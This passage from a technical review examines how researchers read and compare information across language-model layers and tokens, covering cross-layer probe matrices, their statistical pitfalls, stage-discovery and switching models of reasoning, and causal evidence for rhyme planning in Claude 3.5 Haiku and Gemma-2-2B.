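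They also trained probes on all layers but one and tested them on the layer left out. Across six models, accuracy was close to 100% for all intermediate layers. This test is useful because a probe trained on a single layer may rely on features specific to that layer. In the earlier six-layer example, if layer 5 adds a copy of the information along B, a probe trained on a late layer relies partly on that copy. Training on early and late layers together can teach the probe to favour A, the direction they share.

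The matrix in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) looks quite different. The researchers repeatedly asked Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, to choose between two tasks, and used its choices to calculate how strongly it preferred each task. They then trained probes at 20 layers to predict these preferences from the hidden state at the end of a task's description. They scored transfer by the correlation between predicted and actual preferences, which a shifted threshold does not affect.

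The probes formed two groups. Those from layers 2 to 17 transferred poorly to late layers, and vice versa. From about layer 26, each probe worked well on all the other layers in the late group. The weight directions of the early and late probes were also almost at right angles.

The two blocks don't necessarily correspond to two stages. The probes' own scores rose smoothly, from a correlation of about 0.6 at layer 2 to a peak of about 0.83 near layer 30, and Gilg and colleagues found no distinct layer at which the preference appeared. The two groups of probes may also detect different information, even though the label is the same in every cell of the matrix. For example, an early probe could predict preferences fairly well from a task's topic, while a late one detects how the model rates the task.

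The late block also extends well beyond the layers where the researchers could influence the choice. They added the preference direction to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. This influenced the choice mostly between layers 17 and 26, and the effect dropped sharply above layer 35, though probes could read the preference until near the last layer. A large block can therefore consist mostly of information that has already influenced the choice.

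Researchers have also made matrices that compare layers of different models. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) learned a mapping between a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a larger Qwen model, then tested the smaller model's probes for safety-related concepts on the larger one. Probes from layer 14 reached an average AUC of 0.93 at the larger model's layer 24, but probes from layer 7 reached only 0.63 at its last layer. Because the test used a learned mapping, a high score shows that the information can be translated between the two layers, not that both hold it in the same form.

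### Threshold and signal strength

The threshold problem that led King and Dehaene to recommend AUC is worse across layers, because a transformer can make additions at many points, and any addition that is the same for every prompt shifts all the scores together. AUC solves the problem for two classes, and correlation solves it for a continuous quantity such as a preference.

Researchers also have to decide whether to recalculate the feature scaling at each layer. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), researchers moved probes between related models and kept the original model's scaling, so they tested exactly the same probe. Recalculating the scale at each layer instead divides each feature by a different number. This changes the probe's effective weights, and AUC does not correct for it. Both choices are valid, but they test different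 things, so a study should report which one it used.

Differences in signal strength can make a matrix asymmetric in models as well as in brains. Suppose two layers hold the information in the same direction, but the classes differ by 0.6 standard deviations at the weak layer and 1.2 at the strong one. The strong layer's probe has perfect weights, while the weak layer's probe is off by 45 degrees because of noise in its training data:

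| | Tested at the weak layer | Tested at the strong layer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at the weak layer | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Trained at the strong layer | 0.66 | 0.80 |

A probe trained on the weak layer and tested on the strong one does better than the reverse, but only because the strong layer is easier to read. When both probes are tested on the weak layer, the strong layer's probe beats the weak layer's own, which suggests that the two layers share a code. The conjunction test correctly finds no change between them.

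A later layer also produces an asymmetry when it adds a second copy of the information, as in the six-layer example. More training prompts will reduce an asymmetry caused by noise, because they improve the weights at a weak layer, but they will not remove one caused by an added copy.

### Jitter and smearing

Jitter can blur a sharp step across layers, as it does in brain recordings. Suppose a model writes the Texas or California signal at layer 3 for half of the prompts and at layer 5 for the rest. If the classes differ by 1.2 once the signal is written, a probe that reads the right direction will have an AUC of 0.50 at layer 2, 0.66 at layers 3 and 4, and 0.80 from layer 5. If the layer varies more widely, the AUC will rise smoothly, much as the preference scores did in Gemma. You therefore can't tell from the curve alone whether the computation is gradual or happens suddenly at a depth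 that varies between prompts.

Researchers can address this better in models than in brains. The rest of a prompt's content makes its score at any single layer noisy, but subtracting that score from the score at the next layer cancels this content out unless the next layer changes it. Researchers can therefore use a fixed probe and look for the layer where each prompt's score jumps.

*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) trains probes on what each layer adds to the hidden state instead of on the hidden state itself. This removes much of the information carried over from earlier layers. A matrix built from such probes would show which layers write a piece of information in the same form, and a layer that only leaves it in place would no longer score well. But a layer may still repeat or partly erase what it has read, so a good score does not prove that it computed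 something new.

Smearing comes from the filters researchers use to clean brain recordings. A filter replaces each reading with a weighted mixture of neighbouring readings, so a brief signal spreads over time. Some common filters also use later readings, which can make information appear in the data before the brain has it. A matrix from filtered data can therefore have blocks that are too wide and start too early.

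A model's hidden states need no such filtering, and causal attention prevents them from containing information from later tokens. Researchers can still smear a signal by combining data across tokens or layers. The Greek study calculated its statistics over all tokens after "that", so it can't show at which word the model registered the order. Combining layers 20 to 31 also mixes data from both sides of the apparent reversal at layer 22. If a researcher averaged the hidden states over a whole line of verse, a rhyme present only at the last word could seem to be present throughout.

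The remedy is to analyze each layer and position separately, at least in a follow-up analysis, and to include a position where the information can't yet exist. Zacharopoulos and colleagues included such positions by testing the tokens up to and including "that", where the probes stayed at chance. For a rhyme, the tokens before the first line's last word could serve this purpose, if they don't give the rhyme away.

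### Scores below chance

Reversals are common in brain data, and King and Dehaene list their cause as an open question. In one experiment they describe, a classifier learned to identify an image's position on the screen from brain activity at the image's onset. When the image disappeared, the classifier's accuracy fell below chance, as if the same pattern had returned with the opposite sign.

A later transformer layer can produce a true reversal by writing more than is needed to cancel an earlier signal. Suppose an early layer adds 0.6 for Texas and −0.6 for California, and a later one adds −1.2 and 1.2 along the same direction. The early probe's AUC then falls from 0.80 to 0.20, although the information is as easy to decode as before.

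A reversal can also mean that the probe never detected the property it was meant to detect. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements, using only statements without "not", and tested them on negated statements at the same layer. The probes were nearly perfect on statements without "not" from layer 4 onward, but their AUC on negated statements was close to 0 from layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers, they worked on both kinds.

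One likely explanation is that the early probes detected whether the things mentioned belong together. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" mention the same matching pair, but only the first is true. A probe like this could fail on negated statements even if the model's code did not change sign. In a cross-layer matrix built from only one kind of statement, the probe might still transfer well to later layers, making it look as if the model represents truth throughout. Testing the probes on false statements about matching pairs and true statements about mismatched pairs would reveal the mistake.

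Below-chance scores can also come from how researchers split their prompts into training and test sets. Suppose the training set contains the subject-first version of a sentence about a teacher and a student, and the test set contains the verb-first version. With thousands of numbers per hidden state, a probe can learn to associate this teacher and this student with the subject-first class, and it will then mislabel the verb-first version. The Greek study used stratified folds, which balance the two classes but do not ensure that both versions of a sentence land in the same fold. Its probes had only five adjustable numbers, so memorization is an unlikely explanation there, but the risk would be greater if someone repeated the analysis with full hidden states.

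### Shared items and many comparisons

More often, overlap between training and test data makes scores too high. Holding out individual prompts does not always prevent this, because prompts made from the same template share content.

The stricter solution is to hold out whole kinds of content. Štefánik and colleagues kept 100 numbers out of training. Their probe could still recognize those numbers because it treats the code for numbers as a set of sine waves, which extend to values outside the training set. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* trained probes for abstract rules on one vocabulary, tested them on another and then did the reverse. For the Dallas question, one could train a Texas probe on questions that mention Houston or Austin and test it on questions that mention Dallas.

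Gilg and colleagues trained a preference probe, removed its direction from the hidden states, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. Accuracy on familiar topics barely fell, but accuracy on new topics collapsed after the first removal. Many directions could predict preferences within the familiar topics, but only one of them generalized well. Probes trained on two layers may therefore use different directions even if both layers contain the same ones, and comparing the probes' weights would then wrongly suggest that something had changed between the layers.

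Choosing a layer can also leak information from the test prompts. If a researcher tries every layer on them and reports the best one, its score will be too high. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* avoids this by using only the training groups to choose the layer. A researcher who notices an interesting block in a matrix should likewise confirm it with new prompts.

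Cross-layer matrices can also mislead because they have so many cells that some will pass a significance test by chance. A matrix for 40 layers has 1,600 cells, and if there were no real effect, about 80 of them would pass at the 0.05 level. For the 2.56 million scores of the layer-and-token matrix described earlier, the number would be about 128,000. These false positives tend to cluster because neighbouring layers share much of their hidden state, and a cluster can look like a real block.

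Carlson and colleagues list several corrections that neuroscientists use for repeated tests, and report no consensus on which is best. The Bonferroni method sets a stricter threshold for each test, false-discovery-rate methods limit the share of positive results that are false, and cluster methods test groups of neighbouring cells. Cluster methods, such as the one Spaak and colleagues used, suit a cross-layer matrix because they account for blocks that arise by chance. With paired sentences, one should shuffle labels only within pairs, and each shuffle must apply to all layers at once.

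Brain studies usually treat participants as a sample and test whether an effect is consistent across them, which is another safeguard that studies of a single model lack. Zacharopoulos and colleagues used a cluster test with 1,000 permutations, but their main analysis had one model. The values they tested presumably came from the ten cross-validation folds, which are not independent because any two share eight ninths of their training sentences. Replication with new sentences and separately trained models would be stronger evidence than a lower p-value.

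### Different codes with the same matrix

Even a perfectly measured matrix may not reveal how a code changes. In *Temporal Evolution of Neural Codes*, Desbordes, Olasagasti and colleagues (2026) used simulations to show that different kinds of brain activity can produce indistinguishable matrices. A few active units can give the same scores as many, and stronger activity in the same units can look like new units becoming active.

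A simple example reproduces the first case. Suppose two classes differ by 1.2 standard deviations in one unit of one brain at every time point, and by 0.6 in each of four units with independent noise in a second brain. The best classifier for the second brain adds up the four units and separates the classes as well as the single unit does in the first, so every cell of both matrices is 0.80.

The second case depends on how strong the signal is. Below, the late layer either strengthens the signal in its original direction or adds an equally strong one in a new direction:

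| Early class difference | Change at the late layer | Early probe, tested early | Early probe, tested late | Late probe, tested early | Late probe, tested late | Angle between probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Stronger | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0° |
| 1.2 | New direction added | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 45° |
| 4.0 | Stronger | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0° |
| 4.0 | New direction added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 45° |

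The two changes give different matrices when the signal is weak, but when it is strong, almost every score is perfect and the difference nearly disappears. This matters for language models because their probes are often close to perfect. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorization in a 28-layer model, the AUC along a single direction was above 0.99 at every layer. A filled square of such scores would be weak evidence about whether the code changed.

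Desbordes and colleagues therefore propose two additional measures, both based on the classifiers' weights. The rotation angle θ shows how far the direction has turned between two time points. For two sets of weights w₁ and w₂,

cos θ = (w₁ · w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|)

An angle of 0 degrees means the directions are the same, 90 degrees means they have nothing in common, and 180 degrees means one is the exact reverse of the other. The feature density α describes whether a classifier relies on a few features or spreads its weights over many. In the two-brain example, the density would distinguish the one unit from the four.

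Desbordes also co-wrote the Greek study, but it reports neither measure, only the signs of the weights. An angle close to 180 degrees between the middle and late probes would have supported the reversal more directly. It would still not have been conclusive, because the angle has the same weakness as the weights. In the earlier two-feature example, the best weights turn by 53 degrees although the class difference stays the same.

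Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, avoids this problem by measuring angles between differences in class averages instead of between probe weights. The study covers 17 concepts, such as formality and credibility, in 29 language models. It divides each model's layers into regions around the points where a concept is easiest to separate. The average cosine between a concept's directions at the start and end of a region was 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees. Estimation error alone would have given a cosine of 0.970, so the directions did turn. However, Henry ignores the sign of the cosine, so a complete reversal would count as no rotation.

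A direction can stop turning without a stage having ended. Henry removed the concept's direction at the layer just after each region and, for comparison, at another layer of similar depth. The layer after the region gave the better result in only 53% of cases, which is no better than chance. It had looked special in earlier evidence largely because it was deeper.

Probe weights still matter when class averages are used, because the weights determine what a probe can read. *Beyond Fixed Directions* compared class averages with probe weights and found an average cosine of 0.85, or an angle of about 32 degrees, with the largest gap near layer 15. Reporting angles for both would help separate a change in the signal from a change in the surrounding content.

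A measured angle between two directions should be compared with the angle that unrelated directions would have. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* compares two decoders of activity in the parietal cortex, one for when a decision ended and one for what it was. To find out how similar their weights would be by chance, the researchers shuffled one decoder's weights across neurons 10,000 times per recording session. Random directions in a large language model's residual stream are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.2 would be far from random there, even though the corresponding angle of 78 degrees is close to a right angle.

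The other reference is the angle between two probes trained on different prompts at the same layer. If random error contributes as much to each probe's weights as the true direction does, and the errors are unrelated, the cosine between the probes will be about 0.5. That is an angle of about 60 degrees, even though the true direction is the same for both. An angle between layers suggests that the direction has turned only if it is clearly larger than the angle within a layer.

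The rotation angle transfers well to language models because it stays the same if one rotates the whole residual stream. Feature density transfers poorly because such a rotation can change it without changing the model's behavior. For example, a probe that uses a single number in the hidden state has the lowest possible density, but after a rotation the same probe may use thousands. Researchers could make density meaningful by measuring it over units with a more definite role, such as the neurons inside a perceptron or the features found by a sparse autoencoder.

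## Can stage-discovery models be fitted to layers or tokens?

HSMM-MVPA and HMP can count the stages in brain recordings, which a cross-layer matrix can't do. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted either method to a language model's hidden states. Fitting them would be easy, since both need only a table of numbers for each trial, but the result might not mean anything because several of the methods' assumptions fail across layers. In the closest existing work, researchers have proposed phases of processing across layers or fitted regime-switching models to the sentences of written reasoning.

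### Proposed phases across depth

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from language models or swapped neighbouring ones. Changing the first layer ruined the predictions, but the middle layers were robust, and overall the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy. From these and other measurements, the researchers proposed that models go through four phases:

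| Phase | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early layers attend more to the previous five tokens than later layers do |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about the text | Probes improve, but the model makes little progress towards the next token |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn this information into candidate tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear |
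| Residual sharpening | Remove what no longer helps the prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The researchers identified the phases by comparing several curves rather than by fitting a model that estimates the number of phases. They warn that the phases have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap, and that individual tokens may follow a different course from the average.

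Later work supports some of this scheme. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) used causal interventions to locate detokenization and found it mainly in the early layers of every architecture tested. The last phase has less support. When Curth and colleagues read predictions directly from the hidden states during their family-relations task, relation words became likely about two thirds of the way through the layers. In the final layers of almost all the models, the predictions spread out again instead of sharpening.

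The phases also depend on the architecture. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for a three-phase version of them in four models that run the same block of layers repeatedly. In one, Ouro, each pass through the block resembled a complete pass through an ordinary Llama model. Another, Huginn-0125, mixed information between tokens in a pattern that matched no ordinary model the researchers knew of.

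*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) estimated phase boundaries from data. The researchers trained a linear translator at each layer of eight models to predict the next token, then measured how similar the translators' directions were between neighbouring layers. The similarity rose, levelled off and fell across the layers, and they divided this curve into phases covering about 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers. But their procedure places exactly one boundary in each half of the model, so it always returns three phases. The boundaries barely moved when the researchers changed the settings, but they would also be stable on a smooth hump without distinct phases. The translators' accuracy changed continuously across the layers.

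*Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa, December 2026), an intervention study, is more cautious. The researchers switched off attention's contribution in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, from a chosen layer onward at every position except the last, and measured how much the predictions changed. Starting at a later layer generally changed the predictions less, but the curve of effect against starting layer differed between two words in the same prompt. The researchers describe an early, a middle and a late regime, which they call "an interpretive summary rather than a directly identified set of layer boundaries". They show detailed results for only two prompts, but these are enough to show that one set of boundaries need not suit every token.

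### Switching models of written reasoning

Researchers have come closer to a stage-discovery model when studying reasoning that a language model writes out. They take one hidden state at the end of each sentence, compress it to a shorter vector z, and fit a switching linear model:

z(t + 1) = A(s) · z(t) + b(s) + noise

Here t is the sentence number and s is the current regime. Each regime has its own matrix A and vector b, which predict the next sentence's state from the present one. A table gives the probability of moving from one regime to another. A regime is therefore a rule for how the hidden state changes, while a stage in HSMM-MVPA is a typical pattern of activity. Regimes can also recur and, as in an ordinary hidden Markov model, have no typical duration.

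Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted a switching model to about 9,800 chains of reasoning from eight language models. They compressed the final-layer states to 40 principal components, which kept about half of the variance, and chose four regimes. On new chains, the switching model explained 68% of the variance in the next state, compared with 51% for a single linear rule. In a more closely matched comparison, where both models used the 40 components, they explained 74% and 58%.

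One linear rule is clearly not enough, but this is weak evidence for four stages. The researchers removed small changes between sentences before the analysis, which would have removed most of any gradual movement. The chains also had only about 40,000 transitions, roughly four per chain, so a single chain could hardly pass through four lasting stages.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared four base models with versions trained for reasoning. The reasoning versions typically stayed in the same regime from one sentence to the next about 80% of the time, or for runs of about five sentences. The effective number of regimes rose from 2.6 to 5.3 in the smallest model pair, but only from 4.60 to 4.65 in the Llama pair.

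This study has better controls than the earlier one. The method that compressed the hidden states learned to place neighbouring sentences close together, which could create lasting regimes by itself. The researchers trained it on pairs of non-neighbouring sentences instead, and the differences between base and reasoning models remained. When they shuffled the sentences, the regimes became much shorter and the switching model predicted worse than a single linear rule, so the result does depend on the order of the reasoning. However, shuffling would destroy a smooth progression as well as a series of stages, so it can't tell the two apart.

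Harrasse and colleagues also kept the fitted rules but assigned the regime labels to the wrong sentences. Predictions became much worse, which they take as evidence that the regimes are distinct. This test is less convincing because the labels come from the whole chain, including the sentence being predicted. Suppose the changes between sentences were pure noise with an average of zero, and we sorted them into "up" and "down" after seeing them. The group averages would then "predict" 64% of the variance, and mixing up the labels would destroy that success, even though there were no regimes.

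In another experiment, the researchers nudged a base model's residual stream towards transitions typical of the reasoning version. The base model then did better on hard problems it had consistently failed. This suggests that the fitted rules capture something useful, but a nudge in a helpful direction could work even if the regimes are not separate.

A simpler approach groups the hidden states into clusters and counts the transitions between them. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) did this and found that some clusters, such as those for setting up the problem, came mostly at the start, while others came at the end. It interprets the clusters as meaningful phases of reasoning, but smooth change could produce the same pattern. If a hidden state moved at a constant speed along a straight line for 40 sentences, a method set to find four clusters would divide the line into four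 segments of ten sentences each. The clusters would follow one another in strict order, and about 90% of transitions would stay within the same cluster.

### Which assumptions carry over?

The stage-discovery methods make five assumptions that matter here. Each one fares differently across layers and across the tokens of a written chain of reasoning:

| Assumption | Across layers | Across tokens |
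|---|---|---|
| Steps occur in strict order | Doubtful, because steps can overlap | Plausible for short, fixed procedures, but not if the model goes back and checks |
| Events are brief | Fails for hidden states, but may hold for what each layer adds | Plausible for a result the model writes once, but not for a goal it keeps in use |
| Every trial contains every step | Fails if the model sometimes takes a shortcut | Fails for free-form reasoning, but researchers can select similar solutions |
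| Durations vary | Only within a fixed total | Holds |
| Each stage has one shared pattern | Doubtful, because every layer has its own weights | Plausible within one layer of one model |

The assumption of strict order concerns the steps of a computation, and these may overlap even though layers run in a fixed order. A model could work on two parts of a question at the same depth, at different positions or in different directions of the residual stream. Lad and colleagues also found that swapping two neighbouring middle layers did less harm than deleting one, and suggest that the order of some operations doesn't matter. A strict order is more plausible for the two steps of the Dallas question.

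Written reasoning has a clear order, but a language model may repeat a step, such as redoing a calculation after detecting a mistake. HMP allows each event only once per trial, so it would have to treat the second calculation as a new event or ignore it. A switching model can handle the repetition because its regimes can recur.

A hidden state doesn't normally show the brief rise and fall that HMP detects, because the residual stream keeps what each layer adds. Researchers could avoid this problem by fitting HMP to the layers' additions instead. If one layer adds a representation of Texas and later layers don't change it, the additions contain a clear event at that layer. But that event may last only one layer. HMP's template would then be a single number, and template matching, which reduces noise in EEG by combining several readings, would have no effect.

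Information doesn't persist across tokens by default, so a result such as "the state is Texas" could produce a brief event. The fMRI version of HSMM-MVPA, which detects steady patterns, would better suit a goal that guides a whole paragraph.

A model that sometimes goes directly from Dallas to Austin violates the assumption that every trial contains every step. If the model skipped the Texas step on most prompts, HMP could fail to detect that step at all, as happened with the rarest event in the simulations by Weindel and colleagues. Researchers could first use activation patching to select prompts on which the Texas representation affects the answer, but the result would then apply only to those prompts.

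Fitting HMP across layers is difficult perhaps mainly because it requires an event to have a similar pattern on every prompt. Suppose a model retrieves Texas at layer 15 on one prompt and at layer 22 on another. HMP would recognize these as the same event only if both layers wrote the information in a similar form, which they may not do because each layer has separately learned weights. Across tokens, a shared pattern is much more likely because a given layer uses the same weights at every position. That pattern may still not extend to other models. When Carson and Reisizadeh fitted their switching model to Llama-2-70B on one set of problems, it explained 73% of the variance on the same set and 65% on a different set, but only 48% for Mistral-7B on the original problems.

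### Few layers and a fixed total

A model with 30 to 80 layers provides 30 to 80 readings per prompt at each position. A one-second EEG trial provides 100 readings even at the low rate of one every 10 milliseconds, and at that rate a 50-millisecond event covers five readings. During fitting, HMP also keeps successive events at least one template length apart on average, so a 40-layer model would have room for at most eight events if the template were five layers long.

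Adding prompts makes the average pattern of each event clearer, but it doesn't add readings between layers 15 and 16. If a step moves by only two or three layers from prompt to prompt, its position takes too few values for researchers to learn much about the shape of its distribution. They can double the number of readings by separately recording what attention and the perceptron add.

In three of the four looped models Blayney and colleagues studied, the hidden states soon settled into a cycle that repeated with every loop. Counting each repetition of a layer as another step gives many more readings, but in these models the later loops repeat the same cycle rather than extend the sequence of steps.

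The fixed number of layers also makes stage durations harder to interpret. If a 40-layer model has three stages of 10, 20 and 10 layers, and the first takes 14 layers on a harder prompt, the other two must lose four layers between them. A longer first stage will therefore tend to go with shorter later ones, even if the later steps themselves haven't changed.

Researchers also have no response time to check the stages against. One substitute is the first layer from which the correct answer stays the model's top prediction. Curth and colleagues found that in several of the larger models they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier for short chains of family relations than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. A stage model would therefore have only a few layers of variation to explain, and in some language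 models almost none.

### Why smooth change can look like stages

A stage model treats a changing signal as a series of stages, with the signal constant within each one. If the signal instead changes at a steady rate, a model with more stages fits it better, so a search for the best fit will keep adding stages.

Suppose one channel rises by 0.1 at each of 40 layers and has no stages. Individual readings vary around this line with a standard deviation of 1, independently at each layer. To choose the number of stages, a researcher uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which both switching-model studies relied on. BIC rewards a better fit and charges a penalty for each parameter. Here, every added stage needs two parameters, one for its level and one for the layer where it begins. If each layer of each prompt counts as one observation, BIC would typically choose:

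| Number of prompts | Stages chosen | Layers per stage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 1 |

Adding prompts makes the mistake worse, because the improvement in fit grows in proportion to the number of prompts, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number.

Held-out likelihood, which Anderson's group used to test their models on new data, guards well against stages that merely fit noise, but it can't rule out discrete stages fitted to a gradual change. The same gradual change occurs in new prompts, so a model with many stages will predict them well too.

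The missing comparison is a model of continuous drift. Researchers could fit a smooth curve to each channel, let every prompt move along the curve at its own speed, and let the prompt's other content carry over from layer to layer. The different speeds matter because HMP can adjust its timing to each trial. If the drift model couldn't do the same, HMP might win simply by handling jitter better. The researchers would then make two checks:

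1. Does the stage model predict new prompts better than the drift model?
2. Does the stage model find more stages in the real data than in data simulated from the drift model?

Both switching-model studies use a single linear rule as their baseline, which can describe only some kinds of smooth movement. Several linear rules in succession can approximate a more complicated curve, so a switching model could fit better than the baseline even if the movement has no sudden changes.

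A different control is to shuffle the layers. If a stage model fits just as well to layers in random order, it has found nothing that depends on the order of processing. The shuffle should differ for each prompt, because using the same new order for every prompt would preserve each layer's typical pattern and only rearrange the stages.

Shuffling hidden states directly makes the test too easy to pass, because it also removes the persistence that every residual stream has. A stricter version would shuffle what the layers add and then sum the additions again. Each artificial prompt would start and end with the same hidden states as the real one and would still accumulate information, but in a different order. It still can't replace the drift model, because a smooth progression also depends on order.

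### Tests in which the true states are known

With an ordinary language model, nobody knows the correct stages in advance. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on artificial sequences. A hidden Markov model with four states generated each sequence from six symbols, so the true state was known at every position. In the easy condition, the symbols indicated the state fairly clearly, while in the hard condition different states produced much the same symbols. All 15 transformers learned to predict the next symbol almost as well as is mathematically possible.

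The test sorted the transformers' hidden states into four clusters, matched these to the true states, and counted the transitions between them in new sequences. It then compared the result with the true table of transition probabilities. In the first three columns of numbers below, lower values are better and 0 means a perfect match:

| Condition | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Shuffled states | Extra effect of swapping in a different state |
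|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.227 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.072 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.002 |

The last column comes from an intervention in which X replaced a hidden state with one from another sequence, which belonged either to the same recovered state or to a different one. If the model's predictions depend on the recovered states, a replacement from a different state should change the prediction more than one from the same state. This difference was clear in the easy condition, smaller in the medium one and almost absent in the hard one.

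In the easy condition, the recovered transitions were far better than chance, but those from an untrained transformer were almost as good. Its hidden states presumably reflected the symbols it had just read, which were enough to identify the state. Good recovery therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to track states. Written reasoning may often resemble this condition, because words such as "first", "wait" and "therefore" can reveal a phase to any system that registers them.

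In the hard condition, the model predicts almost perfectly, but clustering recovers nothing useful about the states. Failing to find stages is therefore weak evidence that a model works badly or that the process that generated its input has no states.

Real applications would be harder than this benchmark. The clustering method was given the number of states, four, and it used the true labels to match its clusters to them. A researcher studying a large language model would have neither advantage. Every sequence also came from a process with real, separate states, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the method would find states in a process that changes smoothly.

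### One possible fit along each axis

A first attempt could use HMP across layers for two-hop questions and HSMM-MVPA across tokens for written solutions to mathematical problems:

| | Across layers | Across tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 2,000 questions like the one about Dallas, all answered correctly | 2,000 written solutions to problems that need the same kinds of steps |
| Readings | What each layer adds at the last word of the question | The hidden state at one middle layer, once per token |
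| Channels | 10 principal components of these additions | 20 principal components of these hidden states |
| Events or stages | Two events: writing the state and writing the capital | Four stages, such as reading, planning, calculating and answering |
| Durations | Layers between events | Tokens spent in each stage |
| End of trial | The layer from which the correct answer stays on top | The final token of the answer |
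| Parameters | 23 | 88 |

The numbers of events and stages and their names are all hypotheses. Researchers should also fit models with fewer and more events and stages. To check the names in the layer fit, they could train a separate probe to recognize Texas. If the names are right, the probe should begin to succeed at about the layer where the first event occurs on each prompt.

In the layer fit, HMP could also detect false events, because layers typically differ in what they add regardless of the question. Subtracting each layer's average would remove these differences, but it would also remove most of any real step that always happens at the same layer. The researchers could instead subtract each layer's average for one-hop questions such as "The capital of Texas is". This applies Donders' subtraction method to a language model and relies on the same assumption of pure insertion.

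The token fit satisfies more of the assumptions and offers hundreds of readings per trial instead of a few dozen. Its main risk is that it may find only the structure of the text. A model that writes "Let's plan" and then a series of equations will have different hidden states in the two passages, whether or not it follows an internal plan. The researchers should therefore run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model and on the token vectors before the first layer. The fitted stages would suggest staged processing in the trained model, beyond the structure of the text, only if they are absent from both controls and predict new solutions better than a drift model does.

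## Where do language models form a plan for a later word?

Most evidence on this question comes from rhyming couplets, because a rhyme constrains a word that the model will write many tokens later. To meet the four conditions for a staged plan, the model must hold the rhyme early and as a goal distinct from its output. The goal must also shape the words before the rhyme, and those words must change to match when a researcher alters the goal.

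### Candidate rhymes at the line break

The first causal evidence came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked it to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, combining cues about sound and meaning only at the last word.

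They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's perceptrons using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. They then traced which features had raised the probability of "rabbit". An important part of this influence came from the newline after the first line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for the words "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line.

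This tracing describes the imitation, so the researchers also changed the features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the model often wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme changed too. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which led to "like a". In another test, the researchers suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green", from a different poem, at one position after another. The injection affected the last word of the line only when they made it at the newline.

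They also injected "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when "green" was injected and "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit" when "rabbit" was injected. Neither ending rhymes with "light", so the injected goal overrode the rhyme. One of the "rabbit" lines that the researchers present as a success ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal and not only the word.

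In the cases where they worked, these experiments meet all four conditions. The goal is present at the newline. It is more than an output computed early, because the model represents two candidates and writes a different line for each. Suppressing a feature the model had activated by itself shows that later steps use it, and injecting another word changes the line to match.

It is less clear how often Claude plans this way. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their transcoder missed the features in the other half, or the model doesn't always plan. They also chose their main examples from successful traces. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments because Claude's weights are not public.

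### Improvising the same couplet

Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." To test for planning, they looked for an early feature that promotes the target word and whose removal changes the words in between. They found none at any point in the line.

They then inspected the roughly 26,000 features that best accounted for the choice of "habit". One group responded to sounds such as "et", and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the final position. The model seems to have combined sound and theme at the last moment, as Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to do. The result gives no sign of an early goal, but it concerns only one poem. Because the test looks for features that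 promote a particular word, it could also miss a plan that fixed only the sound of the ending.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks. One task was to sort pairs of values by the second value in each pair. The model's solution contained a comma and, eight tokens later, a "1" that selected the second value. A feature promoting "1" was already active before the comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared. This nearly meets all four conditions, but removing a goal is a weaker test than replacing it with another and checking that the code changes to match.

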